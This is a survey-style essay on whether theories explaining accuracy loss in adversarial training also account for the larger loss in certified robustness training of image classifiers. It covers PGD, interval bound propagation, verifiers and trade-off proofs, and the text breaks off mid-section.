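# Whether the accuracy loss found in adversarial training also holds for certified defenses

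## Adversarial training, certified training and the question between them

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to make an image classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for harmful changes to each training image, and the network learns from the altered images. Certified training aims to produce a network for which a computer can prove that no change below a stated size alters the answer. Both usually lower the network's accuracy on ordinary images, and certified training usually lowers it more. Researchers have several competing explanations for the accuracy loss in adversarial training, but it is much less clear whether they also explain the larger loss in certified training.

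### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that the network GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person can't see the difference.

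Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated the noise-like pattern from the network's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. For each pixel, they worked out whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, then moved the pixel by the full 0.007 in that direction. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel, whereas the effects of the chosen pattern add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a chosen change of $\varepsilon$ per input shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels can together change the output a lot.

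The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker may either spread the change across the image or concentrate it in a few pixels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 pixel values per image on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255.

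Radii in different norms can't be compared directly. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and at 36/255 in $\ell_2$. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.43, roughly three times 36/255, even though 36/255 is eighteen times 2/255.

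### One objective, approximated from two sides

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of robust training into one formula, which most later work has kept:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, meaning the loss under the worst allowed change to one image. The outer minimization finds the weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula describes ordinary training.

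The inner maximum is hard to compute because a neural network's loss, as a function of $\delta$, has many local peaks, and nobody can find the highest one with certainty for a network of useful size. Adversarial training searches for a high peak instead. Its standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the radius, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went outside the radius, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group trained with seven such steps per image. The attack stops at an allowed point, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

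Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst-case loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. As they acknowledged, it does not rule out an isolated point with higher loss. Their experiments also showed that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

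Certified training comes at the maximum from above. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can really produce within the radius by a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains all of them. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the cheapest relaxation, carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. The worst point of the larger set is at least as bad as the worst real output, so the loss there is an upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the relation between the two methods as a chain:

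$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{relaxation}}$$

Adversarial training minimises the left end and certified training, in its original form, the right end. A low value on the right proves that the true worst case is no higher, while a low value on the left proves nothing because a better attack might exist. However, the right end can be high either because the network is fragile or because the relaxation includes outputs that the network never produces, and training works to reduce both. Most current methods therefore blend the two ends. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes this blend as an expressive loss, with a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from pure adversarial training at 0 to the pure relaxation bound at 1. A blended loss no longer guarantees an upper bound, so the proof has to come from a separate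 check of the finished network.

### Four measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers want to know robust accuracy, but for most networks it is infeasible to compute exactly, for the same reason as the inner maximum. They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on it.

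Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. Since attacks can miss a harmful change that exists, attack accuracy is an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that the network answers correctly throughout the allowed region. Proofs can fail for images on which the network is in fact robust, which makes certified accuracy a lower bound:

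$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attack}$$

The gap between certified accuracy and attack accuracy varies widely between networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the leading methods under equal conditions, tested CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss, produced a network with 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% attack accuracy, so its robust accuracy is known to within about three points. A network trained with PGD had a higher attack accuracy, 72.41%, but the proof software certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues recorded its certified accuracy as roughly zero.

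The attack results suggest that the PGD-trained network is robust, and the zero is hardly evidence that it is fragile. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but its guarantees are small if those distances are small.

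Papers use labels loosely here. For example, the "robust error" that De Bartolomeis and colleagues report is measured with AutoAttack, so it corresponds to attack accuracy as defined above.

### What a verifier does

A verifier, the software that produces the proofs, takes one image and one radius. It subtracts the network's score for each other class from its score for the correct class and searches for the smallest difference within that radius. If the smallest difference is positive, no change within the radius can flip the network's answer. Any point with a negative difference is a counterexample.

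An exact search takes a lot of computation. Most of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and output zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function and the smallest difference is easy to find. But thirty neurons that can be either on or off within the radius allow up to $2^{30}$ patterns, more than a billion, and real networks can have thousands of such neurons. The problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid the search by computing a bound from a relaxation. They are fast, but when the bound is negative they can only return "unknown".

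Branch-and-bound combines the two. The verifier first tries a relaxation on the whole problem. If that fails, it splits the problem into two cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and computes a tighter bound for each. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the rest again. This finishes quickly when only a few neurons are undecided, but may not finish when many are. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, works this way (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition sets a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150.

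Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. A better verifier can raise it without changing the network, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard cases as often infeasible to verify on a reasonable computing budget.

### Three families of certified defense

Relaxation-based training, which includes IBP and MTL-IBP, puts bounds from a relaxation into the training loss. A verifier then checks the trained network image by image.

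The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network are built so that the network's output never changes by more than its input does. The gap between the two highest class scores then gives a guaranteed radius without a verifier.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A clearer vote certifies a larger radius, though the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

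De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks and smoothing work best in the $\ell_2$ norm. Work on relaxations mostly uses $\ell_\infty$, so the families are hard to compare.

### The question

Suppose we train the same network on the same data three times, using ordinary, adversarial and certified training, with the same radius and norm for the last two. The drop in clean accuracy from ordinary to adversarial training is the loss due to robustness, and the further drop from adversarial to certified training is the loss due to certification. Do the two losses have the same cause, so that whatever explains or reduces the first also explains or reduces the second?

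Little work has directly examined whether certified defenses lose accuracy as adversarial training does. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos observe that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, familiar from adversarial training, "remains mostly unexplored" for deterministic certified training. The question matters in practice. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) write in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that the wide gap between the best empirical and the best certified defenses has severely limited the use of certified ones.

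Some findings about adversarial training are really about the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task on which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Such a result also applies to certified networks if the data, norm and radius are the same, because certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. But since it applies equally to adversarially trained networks, it gives no reason by itself why certified training should lose more accuracy.

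Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for a simple task with two overlapping classes, a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. Certified training on that task therefore needs at least as many examples, and may well need more.

Findings about the network transfer less securely to certified defenses. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could predict the same class for every image after adversarial training, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Nakkiran proposed more generally that accuracy falls because the class of networks is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) contrasts this position with the idea that adversarial training is intrinsically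 flawed. If Nakkiran is right, larger networks should reduce the accuracy loss due to robustness. They reduce the loss due to certification only if the proof method also works on them, and relaxation bounds can be useless for a network that is large enough to be robust.

Findings about the training algorithm are the least likely to carry over to certified training. Adversarial training with a one-step attack sometimes suffers catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist that attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. De Palma and colleagues showed that a certified training method can prevent this when tuned to do so. Such findings should carry over only to certified methods that include the step responsible. For example, MTL-IBP runs an attack during training, but plain IBP does not.

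There are three views of the accuracy losses in adversarial and certified training. The first is that robustness itself reduces accuracy, because the most accurate classifiers rely on patterns in the data that a small change can reverse, and certified networks have to give up the same patterns. The second is that the proof method causes the extra loss in certified training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues connect this loss to unstable neurons, whose on-off state the bounds leave undecided and for which relaxations are loosest. The third is that neither loss is necessary. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) is the best-known statement of this view and concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for image classification. The first two views can both be right, each about a different loss. On ordinary image benchmarks, the third conflicts with the claim that robustness itself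 must reduce accuracy, but it is compatible with attributing the extra loss to today's proof methods.

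## The view that robustness itself costs accuracy

According to the first view, robustness itself lowers accuracy. If this is right, a network that learns to resist small changes to its input loses accuracy whether it was trained with attacks or with relaxation bounds.

### The loss in practice

The amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training depends heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, from 99.2% to 98.8%, even though they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they lost 7.9 points with a limit of only 8/255, or about 0.03.

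The loss also grows with the radius. Tsipras and colleagues trained a narrower network on CIFAR-10 at three $\ell_\infty$ radii and attacked each version at the radius used in training:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

They also tried filling half of each training batch with unaltered images. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%. With very small training sets, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. That advantage shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. This is some evidence against the idea that the loss comes only from a shortage of data, although they tested nothing larger than the standard training sets.

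Later methods have narrowed the loss without removing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust adversarially trained network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ordinary network has 99.50% clean accuracy.

Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, the average gap at 8/255 was 7.92 points and the smallest was 2.18. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average was 8.52 points at 4/255. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published results and did not retrain any networks. Many of the leading robust networks were trained on millions of computer-generated images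 that the ordinary ones were not, so the accuracy loss on equal data may well be larger.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Experiments like these can't show that the loss is unavoidable, since a better algorithm might remove it. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed a task simple enough for a proof. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

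$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The feature $x_1$ is strong because it matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, consisting of random noise with its mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. One weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all $d$ of them reduces the variance of the noise to $1/d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

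Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its average from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which is the average for the other class. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.03, so the attacker needs a radius of 0.06. This is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always $1$ or $-1$.

The bound follows from some bookkeeping. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is wrong, each averaged over the two labels. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

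$$pA+(1-p)B\le\delta$$

Suppose the attacker alters an example whose strong feature is right. The result has the same distribution as an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gives the true answer on the altered example exactly as often as it would make an error on the unaltered one, which is $B$. By the same reasoning, an altered example whose strong feature is wrong looks like a perfectly normal example of the other class, and the classifier gets it right with probability $A$. Accuracy under this attack is therefore $pB+(1-p)A$. Substituting $(1-p)B\le\delta-pA$ gives

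$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta-\frac{2p-1}{1-p}\,A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the last step needs only $p\ge\tfrac12$. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any one attack, so it obeys the same bound.

For $p=0.95$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta=0.01$) can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Lowering clean accuracy by four points, to 95% ($\delta=0.05$), raises this limit to 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature attains it.

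The attack is one fixed shift that doesn't depend on how the classifier works, and the proof holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution, so neither a better network nor more data helps. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard linear classifier when $p$ is at most 0.975 and $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt d$, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives $p$ for both.

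The result requires that the attacker's radius be at least $2\eta$ and that the strong feature sometimes be wrong, and both conditions matter for real data. If the strong feature were always right ($p = 1$), one classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The unavoidable loss in this task, about five points, is essentially the rate at which the strong feature is wrong.

### Natural error and boundary error

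A more general way to describe the conflict comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across. The equation holds for every classifier because each robust failure is one of these two types of error. It doesn't by itself imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero.

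Whether a classifier can have both low natural error and low boundary error depends on how the classes are distributed. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it can't. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that matches these labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

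No classifier can do better than that. Each point in a negative stripe pairs with the point exactly $\varepsilon$ to its right, which lies in a positive stripe. To be robustly correct on the left-hand point, a classifier must also label the right-hand point negative, which is an error. So at most one point in each pair can count as a success.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method, TRADES. Its loss adds a term for accuracy on the unaltered image to a term, weighted by $1/\lambda$, for how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on that image. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same increase raised accuracy under attack from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only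 a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

Such a curve shows what one network can achieve with one algorithm. It is good evidence of a trade-off in practice, but a different algorithm might produce a better curve from the same data, so it is weak evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### Predictive but fragile features

Stripes and Gaussian noise are inventions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether real images contain anything like the weak features. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

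$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images correctly, but an attacker can alter the feature to mislead the classifier.

To find out whether such features exist in CIFAR-10, they took each training image, chose a target class at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. Then they relabelled the image as the target class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

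The network trained on the altered images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for the same procedure on normal training data. The visible content of the altered images was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered images.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version to address the possibility that the alterations also nudged some robust features slightly towards the target class. In this version, the original class determined the target, so all images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible features of these images would do worse on the normal test set, but test accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, test accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with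 fixed ones.

They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to and then training a network on them in the ordinary way. The resulting network had good clean accuracy and was fairly robust, even though its training included no attacks.

These experiments convincingly show that photographs contain fragile, predictive features and that ordinary networks use them. They do not show that the fragile features carry information the robust ones lack, which must be true for the loss of accuracy to be unavoidable. If every image that has a cat's fragile texture also has a cat's robust shape, a classifier can ignore the texture without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a setting, very similar to their theoretical one, in which a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness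 exists but ordinary training does not find it.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, today's best networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, in which case robust training will reduce their accuracy. This is plausible, but it is a claim about current networks, whereas the theorems are relevant to certified defenses because they cover every possible classifier.

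### Why limits on all classifiers reach certified defenses

Suppose someone has proved, for a given distribution of images, norm and radius, that every classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $b(\delta)$. A network produced by certified training is a classifier, so the limit applies to it. Its certificates can't lift it over the limit either, since certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy:

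$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{robust}\;\le\; b(\delta)$$

No step of the argument refers to the architecture, the training loss or the verifier, so it covers both relaxation-based training and 1-Lipschitz networks. It also covers randomized smoothing, apart from the small probability that a certificate is wrong, because the vote over noisy copies of the input is itself a classifier.

For the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the inequality implies that a classifier with certified accuracy $c$ must have a clean error of at least $c(1-p)/p$. With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 95% certified accuracy has a clean error of at least 5%, and one with 60% certified accuracy has a clean error of at least 3.2%.

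The second figure makes it hard to explain the whole accuracy loss in certified training this way. A limit of this kind restricts the most robust networks most, and certified networks are often less robust than adversarially trained ones. In the CTBENCH comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the network trained with MTL-IBP had lower accuracy under attack than the one trained with PGD. If the attacks measure robustness reasonably well, the limit allows the certified network at least as much clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, but certified networks usually have less.

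In the same task, the best robust classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$. Its robustness is trivial to prove because no change smaller than 1 can alter that sign, and interval bounds establish this exactly. Robustness lowers accuracy by about five points here, and certifying it causes no further loss.

For a certified network, the split by Zhang and colleagues gains a further term:

$$1-\text{certified}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}+R_{\text{unproved}}$$

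The new term is the share of inputs on which the network is correct and robust but the verifier has found no proof of robustness. Limits that hold for all classifiers constrain the sum of natural and boundary error, but not this unproved share. They also do not explain why a network trained to keep that share small might have more natural error than the limits require.

This view depends on real images resembling the tasks in the proofs. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that they do not, and that no theoretical trade-off remains under realistic assumptions about how well separated the classes are.

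### A limit computed for certified training

An attempt to put a number on the limit for real data comes from Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can have on a task. It is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that might show either a cat or the back of a dog:

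$$\beta=\mathbb E_x\Big[1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\Big]$$

A robust classifier must give an input's label to all of its neighbours within a given radius. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each example's label evenly over its neighbourhood, which means convolving each class's distribution with a uniform one. They prove that spreading never lowers the Bayes error. It usually raises the error where classes lie close together, because the same inputs receive labels from more than one class. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, another artificial dataset whose classes vary more sharply, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

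The limit on certified accuracy takes another step. After the spreading, they assign every point to its most probable class. They then mark the zone of inputs that lie within the radius of points assigned to different classes, and count the whole zone as errors. Outside the zone they count only the remaining label uncertainty. With $q$ for the distribution after spreading, the smallest possible error is

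$$\zeta=\int_{\text{zone}}q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{elsewhere}}\Big(1-\max_k q(y=k\mid x)\Big)\,q(x)\,dx$$

and the limit is $1-\zeta$. On Moons this gives 85.72%, and a network from certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the limit is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy in the literature had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Zhang and Sun offer the limit as one reason for the slow progress.

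They also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier must give each neighbour both its own true label and the label of the central input. Any doubt about a label then rules out robustness at that input. Under this definition, the certified accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network drops from 60.12% to 54.26%, and on Moons it drops to almost zero. They take this as a sign that the definition of robustness may need rethinking. The 67.49% figure uses the usual, weaker definition.

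There is good reason to doubt that figure, because adversarially trained networks appear to exceed it. The narrow network of Tsipras and colleagues had 69.92% attack accuracy at the same radius. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a network that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. Attack accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so these results don't formally contradict the limit. But for the limit to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss a successful attack of size 2/255 on nearly 8% of all test images, which is hard to believe because it searched a region four times as wide.

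The estimate of label uncertainty is also too high for the benchmark. Zhang and Sun put the original Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST between 3.1% and 5.2%. Even if CIFAR-10's were only 3.1%, no classifier should score much above 96.9% on it, yet the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.50%. Zhang and Sun defend a Bayes error above zero by pointing out that photography and compression destroy information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. That disagreement shows that people find the small pictures hard, but the pictures may still contain the information a network needs to predict the benchmark's label.

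Correcting this estimate would not bring the limit close to 100%, however, because the irreducible errors that Zhang and Sun compute for the two image datasets, 25.0% to 32.7%, are at least six times the Bayes errors. The difference comes from the spreading and from the zone near the boundary. Calculating either requires knowing how densely each class fills the space of images, which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every training image and adds up the bumps. With 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends largely on how wide the bumps are made.

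The formula can also overstate the limit when the distribution is known exactly. For example, suppose two classes lie on a line with an empty gap of $2.5\varepsilon$ between them. A boundary in the middle of the gap is $1.25\varepsilon$ from the nearest example, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Spreading both classes by $\varepsilon$ narrows the gap to $0.5\varepsilon$. The inner edge of each spread-out class is then within $\varepsilon$ of the other spread-out class, and the formula counts that edge as error, in effect allowing for the perturbation twice.

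Even a correct limit of this type would cap only certified accuracy, whereas the loss at issue is in clean accuracy. A network can classify an image correctly without being robust on it, so its clean accuracy can exceed the limit. On Moons, where the limit is 85.72%, the certified network had 89.66% clean accuracy, compared with 91.23% after ordinary training.

A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), studies probabilistic robustness, a milder goal that tolerates a small share of harmful changes within the radius. Bayes error limits accuracy here too, but the bound corresponds to full robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how strictly one defines robustness.

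Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated a far higher ceiling with a different method. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula that predicts performance from network size, data quantity and data quality. Their best network, trained on 300 million images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The formula levels off near 90% when extrapolated to unlimited resources.

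They then showed people the altered images that had fooled this network. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. One horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse. The human study was small, and the extrapolation covers one family of training methods, so neither result is proven for all classifiers. If the estimate is roughly right, a certified defense that scored well above 90% at this radius would have to keep giving the original label to images that people would now label differently. But people easily recognise the unaltered versions, so such a limit on robust accuracy need not reduce clean accuracy.

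## The view that the proof method causes the extra loss

Certified networks usually lose more clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, even though both face the same limits on robustness. According to the second view, the proof method causes this extra loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound is too pessimistic, training keeps changing a network that is already robust, and some of the changes make it less accurate.

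### How interval bounds miss a robust prediction

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that IBP could train large networks. IBP encloses the possible values at each layer in a box with a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for each neuron. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ changes them as follows:

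$$\mu_{k}=W\mu_{k-1}+b\qquad\qquad r_{k}=|W|\,r_{k-1}$$

Here $|W|$ is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of each interval. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

A very small network shows where precision goes missing. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and its output is the first minus the second. Let the output be the correct class's lead over the only other class, so that a positive value means a correct answer. For the input $(1,\ 0.2)$ the output is $1.2-0.8=0.4$. An attacker may now change each input by up to 0.12, and IBP proceeds as follows:

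1. $x_1$ lies between 0.88 and 1.12, and $x_2$ between 0.08 and 0.32.
2. $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.96 and 1.44, and $x_1-x_2$ between 0.56 and 1.04.
3. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The output is at least $0.96-1.04=-0.08$ and at most $1.44-0.56=0.88$.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP can't prove that the answer is safe, even though it is. Both neurons stay on throughout the region, so the output is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which is never below $2\times0.08=0.16$.

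The first neuron falls to 0.96 only when $x_1$ is 0.88, and the second rises to 1.04 only when $x_1$ is 1.12, so the two can't happen at once. IBP combines these extremes anyway, because it stores a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same input. In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer.

### What training on the bounds does to a network

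Gowal and colleagues train with IBP by putting the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class into the usual loss. They mix in the loss on the unaltered image and raise the radius slowly from zero, because training is unstable otherwise.

In the small example, the IBP interval for the output has a radius of 0.48, twice the true radius of 0.24. The excess comes entirely from $x_1$, which reaches the output by two paths with weights $+1$ and $-1$. Their effects cancel in the network, but IBP uses $|W|$, which makes both weights positive, so it adds the effects instead. Training can therefore improve the bound by weakening the connections from $x_1$, even though those connections don't reduce robustness here.

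Suppose it removes them and leaves a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$. The output still matches the original network's everywhere in the attacker's region, and IBP now gives exactly 0.16. The two networks differ elsewhere, such as at $(-1,\ 0.2)$, where the original outputs 0 and the replacement outputs 0.4. If the original network relied on $x_1$ to classify other images correctly, the replacement is easier to certify but less accurate.

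Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how restrictive this pressure is. They define a network's tightness as the size of the smallest box that contains its true outputs, divided by the size of the IBP box. In the example it is 0.5. For two linear layers, the two sizes are

$$|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

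They are equal only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them change the output in the same direction. With $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix free to choose. For $d=100$, that is 199 of 10,000 signs.

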